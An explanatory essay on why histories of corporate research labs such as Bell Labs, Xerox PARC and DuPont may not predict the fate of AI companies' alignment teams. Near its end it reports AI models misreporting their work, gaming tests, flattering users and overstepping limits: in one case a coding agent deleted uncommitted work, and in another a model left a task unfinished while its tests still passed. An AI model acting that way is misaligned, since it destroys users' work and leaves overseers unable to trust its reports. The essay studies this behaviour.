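# Where corporate research lab histories fail as predictors for frontier AI alignment teams

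## Corporate research labs, alignment teams and the comparison between them

For much of the twentieth century, the largest American companies paid scientists to do basic research, which aims at understanding rather than a specific product. AT&T, Xerox and DuPont ran the best-known laboratories, and each later cut its laboratory back or gave it up. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now employ researchers whose work is also only loosely tied to revenue. These researchers study how to make AI systems act as people intend, a problem called alignment. Some observers expect AI companies to cut back or give up their alignment teams too. The reliability of that forecast depends on why the older laboratories shrank and whether the same causes operate inside an AI company.

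### The corporate research lab

A corporate research lab is a central research unit that a company pays for out of corporate funds and partly shields from the demands of its product divisions. A chemist hired by the paint division to stop its paint from flaking does not work in one, however good the chemistry. *The Organization of R&D in American Corporations*, by Arora, Belenzon and Rios, compared firms that had a central lab with firms that left research to their business units. Central research tended to be more scientific, cover a wider range of subjects and have more technical impact. The decentralised firms got fewer patents for their research money, but had faster sales growth and higher market value. This does not prove that closing a central lab makes a company richer, but it suggests why a lab director might have struggled to defend the lab's budget.

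Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone monopoly AT&T, produced the transistor and information theory, the mathematics behind all digital communication. According to Hackaday's *What Would It Take To Recreate Bell Labs?* (2024), its researchers could spend a few years on whatever interested them, with only some pressure to stay near topics that might help the company. They still encountered practical problems, and *Rebuild Corporate Research for a Stronger American Future* (Tsao, 2025) traces both discoveries to such problems. Claude Shannon had faced real problems in cryptography and noisy communications before he recast information as a measurable quantity, and Mervyn Kelly set up the research that led to the transistor because he saw how valuable a compact, reliable amplifier would be.

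Xerox, the photocopier company, opened its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in 1970. Researchers there developed the graphical user interface, the windows and icons most people now use to operate a computer. Works in Progress, a magazine about the history of technology and science, calls PARC the "paradigmatic example" of the corporate lab. According to the magazine, companies built such labs because they put experts from many disciplines under one roof, where they ran into one another, and because being part of a firm kept possible products in view.

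DuPont, whose scientists developed the polymer chemistry behind nylon and polyester, was also a major academic publisher. In the 1960s, according to Arora and Belenzon's *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* (2023), MIT and Caltech together had fewer papers in the *Journal of the American Chemical Society* than DuPont did. Arora and Belenzon put the heyday of the corporate lab between the 1930s and the 1980s. Many leading firms have since closed their labs or turned them towards applications. They name AI as the field where corporate labs still flourish, so a prediction of decline there assumes that this exception will end.

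### What an alignment team does

An alignment team is a group inside an AI company that studies how to make AI systems act as intended, including systems more capable than today's. In *Introducing LawZero*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio lists some of the faults in current models that call for such work: deception, cheating, lying, hacking and self-preservation. The broader term "safety team" also covers groups that test models for dangerous abilities or guard against misuse.

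Product-linked alignment work improves or protects a model that the company sells now or will sell soon. Suppose customers notice that a company's coding assistant has learned to alter a program's tests and then report that the program passes them. A researcher who finds out how training produced this behavior and removes it has made the product better and easier to sell.

Other work has no such buyer. Future systems may produce plans, proofs or code that no human can check, and researchers want to know how people could still supervise them. One way to study this today is to train a strong model on the judgements of a much weaker one, which stands in for future humans, and see whether the strong model copies the weak one's mistakes. Long-horizon alignment work is work like this, aimed at future systems and with no expected use in a current product. The boundary between the two kinds of work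 is loose, and a method can move from one to the other.

The most relevant companies are the frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. At the end of 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have alignment teams. OpenAI also employs alignment researchers, though it has dissolved more than one separate safety team. The companies compete for these researchers. Brandom (2026), in *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster*, reported that Anthropic was pulling alignment researchers away from OpenAI.

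Journalists often call AI companies "labs", which confuses the comparison with past corporate research labs. OpenAI corresponds to AT&T, and its alignment researchers correspond to the scientists at Bell Labs. Google DeepMind fits less neatly because it began as a research company, became a subsidiary of Google's parent and now also builds Google's AI products.

### Why people compare the two

Corporate research labs and alignment teams are alike in their position. Both do research whose commercial value nobody can predict, and both work inside a profit-seeking firm that can redirect them.

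A company can redirect research without closing a lab or team. Researchers at AI companies depend on computing time, so whoever allocates it has considerable influence over what research gets done. Fortune (2026) reported frequent complaints from the established companies that they lack the capacity to do open-ended research, train their newest models and serve existing customers all at once. A new boss can also redirect research. In June 2025 Meta, the parent of Facebook, invested $14.3 billion in the data-labelling company Scale AI and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new AI division. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, began reporting to Wang, while Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, turned to rapid deployment of AI products after a model had fallen short of expectations. Fortune (2025) described the change in an article about LeCun's reported departure. LeCun did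 not run an alignment team, but Meta could have made the same decision about one.

People disagree about how far product work crowds out research. One person quoted in *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* called original blue-sky research at OpenAI "quite tough". Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, answered that long-term, foundational research still takes most of its computing and investment. Chen's answer does not separate alignment research from research that makes models more capable, so both people could be right whether alignment is doing well or badly.

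Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in the Nobel Prize's interview *Demis Hassabis* (2024) that the golden eras of places like Bell Labs had inspired him to create a similar place, where experts from many disciplines would have plenty of computing and work on fundamental questions. The interviewer asked whether private ownership made a difference, and Hassabis thought it didn't. He said that research needing so many computers costs a lot of money, and he saw no reason not to take that money from the private sector.

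*The Next Bell Labs*, an online essay, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the most plausible hosts for a corporate lab as broad as the old ones. It argues that AT&T funded research from monopoly profits, and that these companies hold a different kind of monopoly, over computing clusters and engineering talent. Its blueprint reserves 15 per cent of the computing hours in a designated budget for exploratory work, and makes alignment one of six departments in an imagined lab at OpenAI. The monopoly claim is the argument's weak point, because the three companies compete with one another even though each owns a scarce input. The essay itself lists as a risk that such firms "live or die by market competition and investor sentiment", which AT&T did not.

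The same history also serves as a warning, and *Do Not Disturb My Circles* (Dubach, 2026) uses Hassabis as the example. In Dubach's account, DeepMind, like Bell Labs, once had money from a near-monopoly (in its case Google's search advertising) and insulation from the short-term demands of product units. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google hurried to respond, and Hassabis ended up in charge of consumer products he had never wanted to focus on. Hassabis has said that if he had had his way, AI would have stayed "in the lab for longer". Dubach rejects the reply that chatbot revenue pays for the science, arguing that Google was already paying for it before the race began.

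Dubach's parallel between Bell Labs and DeepMind holds better for DeepMind's loss of protection than for what followed. By the figures in the same essay, Bell Labs' research staff took most of two decades to shrink, which contradicts the essay's claim that the lab died "the moment that protection was removed." DeepMind still produces many scientific projects, which Dubach describes with some admiration.

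Sam Altman of OpenAI, Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos all want to recreate Bell Labs, but according to a Quartz article, the drive for growth and shareholder value that made them rich is what made such research impossible at AT&T, IBM and Xerox. Most of the article's examples are separate ventures, such as Episteme, a science company that Altman backs. Rogers (2026), in *Bell Labs 2.0?*, draws on the same history to call Episteme's aim of freeing research from bureaucracy "a tall task". Neither article is much evidence about a research group that is part of an AI company and reports to its executives.

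None of these people is talking mainly about alignment. Hassabis and Dubach have in mind science such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. Worries about safety research inside companies developed separately, usually with no mention of Bell Labs. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on an effective altruism forum, advises against joining a frontier AI company even to do safety research, because people who plan to do so misjudge the company's priorities and incentives. Bengio set up LawZero as a nonprofit to put safety ahead of "commercial imperatives". The forecast combines these two lines of thought, reasoning that if profit-seeking companies gave up on research that had produced the transistor, they probably won't keep paying for long-horizon alignment work.

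### Forecasting from past cases

Reference-class forecasting judges a new case by how similar past cases turned out. To estimate whether an AI company will still fund long-horizon alignment work in ten years, a forecaster picks a set of similar past cases (the reference class), finds out how often each outcome occurred, and takes that frequency as a first estimate. The forecaster then adjusts for what is special about the company, such as its finances, its staff and the promises of its leaders. If, say, eight in ten central labs had lost most of their basic research within thirty years, the estimate for a new one would start near 80 per cent. Past cases come first because people inside an organisation nearly always think their own case is special, and a founder's promises sound much the same whether or not the company goes on to keep them.

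The old labs are an awkward reference class. The famous ones are few, and people remember them partly because their fall makes a good story. Most of them also declined in one country over the same few decades, so ten of them provide less evidence than ten independent cases would. In *Lessons from history's greatest R&D labs*, Gilliam looked to the old labs for lessons for a new AI research company, Answer.AI, but cautioned that "none are a perfect analog". Gilliam also thought that DeepMind had managed to operate as an ambitious research lab on investors' money in its early years, but that doing so takes strong resistance to investor pressure.

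No past case matches exactly, so the number of differences doesn't show that a comparison fails. A difference matters only if it changes a cause of the old outcome. For example, metallurgists at Bell Labs purified germanium crystals, while alignment researchers run experiments on racks of processors. This difference doesn't change the forecast, because in both cases the work uses up money or machines that the company could use for its products.

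Market structure is different. Many of the old labs belonged to large companies in concentrated industries, and Arora and Belenzon think this helped protect them from spillovers, in which rivals use a company's research. Tsao similarly says AT&T could give its discoveries away because it was a monopoly. A frontier AI company has close rivals who read its papers and hire its staff. If protection from rivals kept the old labs going, a company that never had it will probably give up open research sooner, unless its rivals' use of the findings does it very little harm. This difference passes the test, and it makes the outlook for the researchers worse.

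Four differences between alignment teams and the old labs could be put to the same test. Customers have little use for an AI system that ignores or deceives them, so a company needs some alignment work to sell its products. The founders of some frontier AI companies gave safety as a reason for starting them, whereas AT&T, Xerox and DuPont existed to sell telephone service, copiers and chemicals. Many people in AI expect far more capable systems within a few years, so work on future systems may be used much sooner than basic research at Bell Labs was. The old labs could point to an invention, whereas successful safety research often means that a harm never happens.

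## Why companies cut basic research, and five forecasts from that history

That test requires a list of what caused the decline in corporate basic research, because a difference between the old labs and alignment teams changes a forecast only if it affects one of those causes. Economists have studied the decline for years and agree on much of the explanation. Companies cut basic research less than the stories about closed labs suggest, so this section starts with the size of the decline.

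### How far the decline went

The US National Science Foundation surveys companies on what they spend on research and development (R&D). "Research" in these surveys covers basic and applied research, while "development" means turning existing knowledge into products. Arora and Belenzon found from the surveys that research fell from about 30 per cent of American business R&D in 1985 to less than 20 per cent in 2015. For every dollar companies spent on applied research, they spent about 51 cents on basic research in 1985 and about 43 cents in 2015.

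Although the share fell, business spending on research rose during the 1980s and then barely grew between 1990 and 2010, while total R&D kept growing. *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2020) plots newer NSF figures, in which the share fell from over 31 per cent in 1985 to about 20 per cent in 2008 and then levelled off. Across the United States as a whole, including universities and government laboratories, basic research rose from 9 per cent of R&D in 1953 to 15 per cent in 2023, according to *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*, a release from NCSES, the NSF's statistics centre.

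Individual companies' publication records show a similar decline. In *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi counted the papers published by more than 4,000 listed American companies between 1980 and 2006. Part of the fall in the average came from newcomers that had never done much science. But companies that were already publishing in the early 1980s also cut back, from about 19 papers a year to about 14 a decade later. Most of the drop was in the better papers. Output in the most influential quarter of journals fell by about a third, while output in the least influential quarter hardly changed.

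Arora and colleagues think the drop in papers is unlikely to be mainly a result of companies continuing to do science but no longer publishing it, though they can't rule that out. The NSF's spending figures also fell, and those don't depend on what companies publish. Investors also began paying less for a company's record of scientific papers, while the amount they paid for patents held steady. If publishing had merely become more costly, an existing record should have gained value, because competitors would have found it harder to build one.

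The best-known companies differ a good deal from one another. The headcounts and DuPont's figures below are from Arora and Belenzon, and the figures for IBM's papers and patents are from Arora and colleagues.

| Company | What the figure counts | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE | Doctorate holders in the corporate lab | 1,649 in 1979 | 475 in 1998 |
| IBM | Doctorate holders in research | 1,300 in 1979 | 1,200 in 1998 |
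| IBM | Scientific papers a year | 1,212 in 1992 | 602 in 2006 |
| IBM | Patents a year | 853 in 1992 | 3,626 in 2006 |
| DuPont | Papers with a DuPont first author | about 749 in 1994 | 245 in 2015 |
| DuPont | US patent filings | about 1,600 in 1994 | about 3,500 in 2012 |

GE lost most of its researchers with doctorates while its sales grew from about $25 billion to $100 billion, so lack of money was not the reason. IBM kept nearly all of its doctorate holders but changed their work. In 1989 it began requiring its scientists to earn between a quarter and a half of their performance points through patents, and in the mid-1990s its chief executive, Louis Gerstner, turned research towards commercial uses. DuPont began to stress the business potential of its research projects in the 1990s. In January 2016, after pressure from the activist investor Nelson Peltz, it closed its central lab and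 merged it with the engineering division. Both IBM and DuPont kept inventing but moved their researchers closer to products, and their patents rose as their papers fell.

### What a company gains and loses from its own research

The two most important quantities in the economists' account are internal use, which is how much a company uses its own research in its own products, and spillout, which is how much its rivals use that research. Arora and colleagues include both in a small model in their study of spillovers.

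Two companies, numbered 0 and 1, sell competing products. Company 0 does research and company 1, for simplicity, does none. Company 0 first chooses an amount of research, r₀. Both companies then choose how much innovation to produce, d₀ and d₁, and finally they compete for customers. Company 0's research makes its own innovation cheaper. It may also make company 1's innovation cheaper, because company 1's engineers can read the papers. Company 0 wants to make its payoff, v₀, as large as possible:

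v₀ = Π₀(d₀, d₁) − φ(r₀; λ)d₀ − γr₀

Π₀ is the profit company 0 earns in the product market, which depends on its own and its rival's innovation. φ is what one unit of innovation costs company 0, and it falls as research rises. λ is how well the company learns from its own research, and γ is the price of one unit of research. θ is how well the rival learns from company 0's research. It doesn't appear in the formula, but it affects the payoff through d₁.

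The company should keep adding research until one more unit would leave its payoff unchanged. At that point:

(∂Π₀/∂d₁)(∂d₁/∂r₀) − d₀(∂φ/∂r₀) − γ = 0

The symbol ∂ marks a small change, so ∂φ/∂r₀ means the change in φ that follows from a little more research. The equation has three parts:

- (∂Π₀/∂d₁)(∂d₁/∂r₀) is the loss from spillout. ∂Π₀/∂d₁ is the change in company 0's profit when its rival innovates a little more, and it is negative because the rival's better product takes customers. ∂d₁/∂r₀ is the extra innovation the rival produces when company 0 does a little more research, and it is normally positive. A negative number times a positive one gives a loss.
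- −d₀(∂φ/∂r₀) is the gain from internal use. Research lowers the cost of innovation, so ∂φ/∂r₀ is negative, and the minus sign in front turns it into a gain. The saving applies to every unit of innovation, which is why d₀ multiplies it. A company that turns out many new products gets more from the same discovery than a company that turns out few.
- −γ is the cost of the extra research.

The equation has no term for changes in company 0's own innovation, d₀. The company has already chosen the d₀ that maximizes its payoff, and a small change from that level barely affects the payoff.

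If λ rises, research becomes more valuable and the company does more of it. If θ rises, the company does less. The prediction about quantity is certain only when neither company's innovation plans depend on the other's. Otherwise, a rival's progress might push company 0 to innovate harder and so want more research, though the spillout still makes the company worth less. The model also assumes that a rival's use of a finding hurts the company that made it, which is true of a better transistor but may be false of a safety result.

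An invented example shows how good research can lose its funding. Suppose a project costs a company $10 million and saves it $25 million in developing its own products. Rivals read the resulting papers, improve their own products and take sales worth $8 million. The project's net value is $7 million (25 − 10 − 8), so the company funds it. Some years later, the rivals employ more scientists and copy faster, so their use of the same kind of project costs the company $18 million. The net value falls to −$3 million (25 − 10 − 18), and the company cuts the project, even though the science is as good as before and still saves it $25 million.

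The company could also keep the project and stop publishing. If secrecy brought the loss from rivals down from 18 to 6, the project would be worth 9 again. But good scientists like to publish, and some will go to an employer that lets them.

To test whether real companies behave this way, Arora and colleagues matched about 800,000 papers published by American listed companies from 1980 to 2015 to the patents that cite them. They counted citations from a company's own patents as internal use and citations from other companies' patents as spillout, which they weighted more heavily the more the two companies' sales overlapped. Companies with at least one cited paper received about 3.9 citations a year from their own patents and about 8.6 from other companies' patents. The weighting reduced the 8.6 to 3.1, because much of the outside use came from companies that took few customers from them.

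Companies published more research when their own patents had drawn on their earlier science, and less when rivals' patents had drawn on it. The link with internal use held for recent papers and for valuable patents, but not for older papers or minor patents. The stock market value of a company's research also rose with internal use and fell with use by rivals.

A promising field attracts a company and its rivals at the same time, which can hide the damage that rivals do. To correct for this, the economists used differences in R&D tax credits between American states, which change how much rivals patent for reasons unrelated to the science. The estimated harm was larger after this correction. By these estimates, a company needed roughly two extra citations from its own patents to make up for three from close rivals.

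Over the period, the rate at which patents cited company science rose by about 350 per cent for rivals' patents and about 150 per cent for companies' own. By a rough calculation in the same study, the two changes together account for up to 40 per cent of the fall in corporate papers. In the published version, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021) expect companies to reduce research's share of R&D as they become more sensitive to rivals' use of their science.

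The 2020 study describes these results as associations and does not claim that they are causal. The tax-credit method deals only with the rivals' side, so the estimate for internal use could still be too high. The sample consists of manufacturers and the measure depends on patents, so data of this kind would not capture an AI company's secret improvements to its training method. The model's logic probably applies to such a company better than the estimates do.

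### Substitutes, monopoly and investors

By that rough calculation, the changes in spillout and internal use together explain at most 40 per cent of the fall in papers. Another cause is that companies could increasingly get their science elsewhere. When the first big labs opened, American universities did little research that industry could use, so a company that wanted a steady supply of inventions had to produce them itself. After the Second World War, federal money built up the universities, and from the 1980s they patented and licensed their discoveries much more actively. Start-ups turned many of these discoveries into products that a large company could buy. Arora and Belenzon cite a survey in which 49 per cent of innovating firms said their most important new product of 2007 to 2009 had come from outside.

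Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D*, tested this idea using changes in federal research budgets that depended on which politicians sat on the committees in charge. University inventions replaced companies' own research, while university-trained PhDs had the opposite effect and helped companies innovate. Abstract knowledge on its own made little or no difference.

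The growth of outside science also made it harder for one company to keep control of a discovery. Andrew Odlyzko, a former Bell Labs researcher, compared xerography with high-temperature superconductivity. Xerox began selling copiers in 1950, thirteen years after the invention of xerography, and hardly anyone else was working on the technology. Xerox patented a range of related techniques and had the market to itself for over two decades. When two scientists at IBM's Zurich lab announced high-temperature superconductivity in 1987, groups at several universities and at Bell Labs made important further discoveries within weeks. If superconductivity had become a big business, IBM would have had to share the market.

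AT&T faced neither problem for most of the century. As a regulated monopoly, it could charge telephone subscribers enough to cover its costs and earn a permitted return, and it had almost no rivals. At its peak in the late 1960s, Bell Labs employed 15,000 people, about 1,200 of them with doctorates. However, the 1956 settlement of a government antitrust suit, filed in 1949, required AT&T to license all 7,820 of its existing patents royalty-free to any American company.

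That settlement illustrates the model well because it produced much spillout that did AT&T little harm. According to a study that Arora and Belenzon describe, later innovation based on the patents rose by 21 per cent outside telecommunications but did not rise significantly within it, where AT&T still kept competitors out. Companies such as Texas Instruments built a semiconductor industry on the transistor without taking AT&T's telephone customers. In the equation, ∂d₁/∂r₀ was large and ∂Π₀/∂d₁ was close to zero.

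The government ended AT&T's monopoly by breaking up the company in 1984. In 1996 AT&T placed Bell Labs in a new company, Lucent, and AT&T's R&D budget dropped from $4,083 million to $640 million in a year. Lucent, which had to sell equipment in a competitive market, published about 1,400 papers a year in the 1990s and about 750 a year in the following decade.

Some wider evidence suggests that market power helps research. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2021), from an American technology-policy think tank, reports that firms in concentrated industries published 3.5 times as much research as firms in competitive ones. The figure comes from a study of how corporate science first arose, and large firms can afford more research for reasons besides weak competition. Arora and colleagues note that other economists have found American markets becoming more concentrated in recent decades, which should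 have reduced the harm from spillout. To explain this puzzle, they suggest that companies may still have market power but expect to lose it sooner.

Antitrust policy also led companies to invest in their own research, because a company like DuPont could not easily grow by buying others while the government discouraged mergers. When enforcement relaxed in the 1980s, buying a start-up became a realistic alternative to running a lab.

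Investors also pressed large companies, from the 1980s, to sell off unrelated businesses and concentrate on what they did best. A company with many product lines has a fair chance of using whatever its scientists find, so a narrower company gets less from the same research. The scanning tunnelling microscope won two IBM scientists the Nobel Prize in physics in 1986. Ralph Gomory, once IBM's research director, told Arora and Belenzon that IBM played down the discovery to investors for fear that the share price would drop.

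Investors' role in the decline is less clear than that anecdote suggests. If impatient shareholders were the main cause, privately held companies should have kept up their research. Arora and colleagues found that between 1997 and 2007, the number of papers from European companies fell at about the same rate whether the company was publicly traded or privately held. Peltz hastened the end at DuPont, but the lab's output had already been falling for two decades.

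### Xerox PARC and the difficulty of insulation

Research projects run for years and offer few milestones that an outsider can judge, so a product manager with quarterly targets will tend to underfund them. Arora and Belenzon conclude that research inside a company survives only if it is insulated from such pressure. But insulation makes it easier for scientists to lose touch with what the company sells, and for product staff to ignore what the scientists find. In the model, this corresponds to a low λ. A company that can't absorb its own lab's results gains little from them, however good they are.

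Xerox PARC is the usual example. In the 1970s its researchers built a personal computer with a graphical user interface, the Ethernet system for linking computers, and the laser printer, but Xerox, a copier company, made little from any of them. A government-funded group at the Stanford Research Institute had already developed the mouse and early versions of the interface, and PARC hired many of its people. Steve Jobs visited PARC in 1979 and used what he saw in Apple's Lisa and Macintosh computers. Charles Simonyi, who had written PARC's word processor, left for Microsoft and oversaw the creation of its Office programs.

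The laser printer was close to Xerox's main business, and the company profited handsomely from it. Arora and colleagues think that inventions of this kind let Xerox recoup its investment in PARC, at least for a time, and they are probably right. The popular account of PARC, which tends to leave out the printer, is wrong to say that the lab invented the future and earned nothing. The printer and the computer both came from the same insulated lab, and Xerox used the one that its existing staff knew how to make and sell.

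Tighter control did not solve the problem. When Xerox later set up separate companies to develop PARC's inventions, it pushed the researchers to look for applications near its existing businesses, which discouraged experiments that might have led to new businesses. Odlyzko thought Bell Labs had found a better balance. Its scientists' loose connection to the telephone business kept them on real problems but let them work on those problems for years. Almost any advance in electronics or communications could improve AT&T's enormous network, so a company with a narrower business would find that balance harder to copy.

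### Companies that the famous stories leave out

The famous labs are a skewed sample, and even the companies that ran them can look different over a longer period. GE published about 600 papers a year in the 1980s and about 470 in the 1990s, but output then recovered to about 760 a year and reached nearly 1,000 between 2010 and 2015. GE's total R&D grew faster than its papers, so research still shrank relative to development, but a forecast in 1998 that GE was finished as a scientific company would have been wrong.

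Drug companies are the largest exception. Pfizer published about 1,600 papers a year in the 2000s and about 2,000 a year in the early 2010s. Life science companies published about one paper per patent in the 1980s and three to five per patent in later decades, while in computing and electronics the ratio fell by more than half. Arora and Belenzon give several reasons. Patents protect drugs better than they protect most products, so rivals can read a paper without being able to sell what it describes. Regulators want evidence before they approve a drug, and doctors want it before they prescribe one, so published trials help sell drugs. Federal spending on medical research also rose from $2.5 billion in 1980 to $29 billion in 2015, and companies could build on the results.

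These reasons fit the model well, since they amount to low spillout and high internal use. Shvadron (2024), in *Essays on Corporate Science and Firms' Interactions with Academia*, also supports the model by showing that companies did less further research in an area after losing some patent protection there. But Shvadron also found that when outside scientists built on a company's paper, the company's own researchers went on to publish and patent more, and that the benefit was greatest for companies that led their field technically. A company may therefore have good reason to encourage university groups to use its research, even if it wants to keep competitors from doing so.

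The long decline may also have partly reversed. According to ITIF's *Megafirms’ Share of Novel Patent Applications Had Risen to 32-33 Percent* (2023), the largest firms' share of patents that combined technologies in a new way fell from 22–23 per cent in the early 1980s to 14 per cent in 2000, then rose to about a third in 2016. A later version of the underlying study, *Mega Firms and New Technology*, links the recovery to the firms' growing cash holdings and their wider range of technologies. This fits the older history, in which narrow scope and impatient investors helped cause the decline. Patents are not basic research, but Shvadron also found large increases in corporate papers in AI, quantum computing and robotics.

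This history suggests that companies will tend to cut research when rivals gain more from it, when they can buy substitutes, or when their own product staff can't use it. Companies have often kept research going when none of these conditions held.

### Five forecasts

This history gives five forecasts for alignment teams. Data on thousands of companies support the forecasts about money and publication, but those about separate groups, unused results and timing depend mostly on a few cases.

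1. Money moves to work that products use. The cause is the internal-use term in the model: a company pays for research that makes its own innovation cheaper, and the data suggest that only recent science used in valuable inventions earns further funding. An AI company should therefore favour product-linked alignment work over long-horizon alignment work. The forecast concerns shares. American companies spent as much on research in 2010 as in 1990 while its share of R&D fell, so an alignment team could grow every year and still fit the pattern, if the long-horizon part of its work grew more slowly than the rest.

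2. Companies absorb or close separate groups. Absorption means transferring a separate group's staff and duties into research or product units, as DuPont did when it merged its central lab with engineering. The cause is the price of insulation. Managers who see a research group drifting away from the business can bring it closer by ending its independence, and a group with its own name and budget is an easy target when a new chief executive or investor looks for savings. For alignment teams, this forecast predicts reorganisations in which the separate team disappears and many of its members keep working at the company.

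3. Publication falls as rivals gain from it. The cause is spillout. A company that loses from rivals' use of its findings can cut the research or keep it secret, and secrecy is often the cheaper choice. Papers should disappear first where a close competitor could put the method straight into its own models. They should last longest where the readers are mainly academics whose further work helps the company, or where customers and regulators want published evidence, as they do with drugs.

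4. Insulated groups' results go unused. A company that protects its alignment team from product demands may avoid absorbing it and still get little from it, because the people who build the products never adopt what the team finds. This is the PARC problem. The laser printer suggests an exception for findings that fit what the product units already do. The forecast would fail if a well-protected team regularly changed how the company trained its main models, including in ways that the product units had not asked for.

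5. Decline is slow and follows lost market power or investor pressure. AT&T placed Bell Labs in another company twelve years after its monopoly ended. IBM's papers took fourteen years to fall by half, and DuPont needed about two decades to go from its first doubts about research to closing the lab. Market power gave these companies room to pay for work that rivals could use, and investors let them do so until growth slowed or an activist bought shares. On this pattern, an AI company should keep its alignment team while its position is strong and reduce it over years once competitors catch up or shareholders want profits. A company that closed such a team within a year or two of founding it, with revenue growing fast and investors eager to put in more money, would contradict the forecast, and the explanation would have to come from somewhere other than the history of the old labs.

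## Alignment work that companies need in order to sell products

Under the first forecast, money moves to work that products use. This hurt basic research at DuPont, because much of that research served no product. An AI company sells a model's behavior, so some alignment work is also product development. This protects an alignment team to the extent that customers would miss its work.

### How a safety idea became ChatGPT

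The clearest case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of text. It can then continue almost any passage, but it may respond to a question with more questions, because many web pages list questions together. The version of RLHF that OpenAI used in its products adds three steps to this initial training.

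1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the company trains the model to imitate them.

2. The model writes several answers to the same request and people rank them. The company then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. The reward model gives every answer a score, r, and the scores of two answers, A and B, imply a probability that a person would prefer A:

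   P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A and B have equal scores, the probability that a person chooses A is 50 per cent. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, it is about 73 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match people's choices as closely as possible.

3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity to maximize is the average of r − βD, where D measures how far the model has moved from the version produced by step 1, and β sets the penalty for moving. Without the penalty, the model tends to drift towards odd text that the reward model happens to overrate.

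The score is only an estimate of what people will like, and people sometimes like an answer that is false or bad for them. Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work at OpenAI, expected such problems from the start. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023) describes RLHF as groundwork for more ambitious methods of supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily judge. One such method is debate, in which two AI systems criticise each other's arguments in front of a human judge. Like RLHF, debate requires training a model on expensive human judgements, which most machine-learning researchers Christiano spoke to in the mid-2010s thought impractical.

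Christiano first wrote about the idea in 2015 and joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. In the first experiments, agents in simulated environments learned simple behaviors. A trial with language models that year did not look promising enough to scale up, but a larger team under Geoffrey Irving completed a language-model version in 2019. A follow-up project made the method seem ready for production, and some of the researchers then began applying it to OpenAI's products and became a separate team under Ryan Lowe.

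That team's result, InstructGPT, appeared in early 2022. OpenAI paid people, called labelers, to judge answers, and they preferred those of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a model with more of them is more expensive to run. The labelers' judgements had also shaped the training, which may have biased the result in InstructGPT's favor, although OpenAI found similar preferences among labelers who had supplied no training data. A company that can please customers with a model less than a hundredth of the size saves money on every answer, and in the economists' model this saving is a very large internal-use term.

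ChatGPT followed in November 2022. Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, traces its origins in *What just happened?* (2026), a history of alignment research at the AI companies. He writes that ChatGPT inherited much of its code from WebGPT, a project that let a model browse the web. John Schulman, who ran WebGPT, had justified it partly as alignment work, arguing that a model that could look things up would be more honest. By January 2023 ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users.

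DeepMind had a similar experience with Sparrow, a chatbot that its researchers presented as alignment work. Sparrow later helped in the development of Gemini, Google's main model. Hassabis had doubted that RLHF would work, but Ngo quotes him as later saying, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

RLHF resembles Xerox PARC's laser printer more than PARC's personal computer. The researchers who developed RLHF had long-term aims, but their method improved what the company was already making, and product staff adopted it within about five years.

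### Faults that customers notice

Human feedback also helped cause one of OpenAI's product failures. On 25 April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users soon posted examples of it flattering them and praising bad or even dangerous ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It later wrote that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that it believed this and other changes had weakened the reward that limited flattery. The update had done well in standard tests, and users in a trial had liked it. A few expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

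Customers' complaints led OpenAI to withdraw the flattery that their ratings had helped produce. But when the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people missed the older model's warmth that it soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. The good commercial reasons a company has to remove flattery that embarrasses it are much weaker when people enjoy the flattery.

Coding agents, which edit files and run commands for programmers, provide larger-scale evidence. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analyzed logs of 20,574 sessions with products such as Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Claude Code. They used a language model to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its actions, discarded those that the log didn't support, and kept 16,118. Two experts checked a sample of 200 and judged 93 per cent to be genuine.

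The agent broke an explicit instruction in 38 per cent of the episodes and misreported its own work in 23 per cent, usually by claiming success too early. In around nine in ten episodes, the only harm to the developer was wasted effort and lost trust. Eleven episodes did damage that was hard to reverse. In one, an agent rewrote a project's version history and deleted work that the developer had not yet committed.

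Between February 2025 and April 2026 the number of such episodes per user message fell, as one would expect if companies were responding to annoyed customers. But violated instructions and false reports made up a growing share of the remaining episodes, while the share involving faulty code shrank. Tang and colleagues suggest that how companies train the agents may explain this. An automatic test can check whether code runs, but it is harder to measure whether an agent respected a request or described its work honestly.

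These figures include simple misunderstandings, which many alignment researchers would not call misalignment, and leave out faults that the developer missed or fixed without comment.

*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a 2026 essay from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, is mainly about faults that go unnoticed. Its author had been giving long, difficult tasks to two Anthropic models, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. In one case, the author asked the model to convert a program to a different way of running tasks. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program running on the old ones, so the existing tests still passed, and its report played down how much it had left undone. When asked directly whether it had made the change, the model admitted that it hadn't. The author had the impression that models were improving faster at making their work look good than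 at the work itself.

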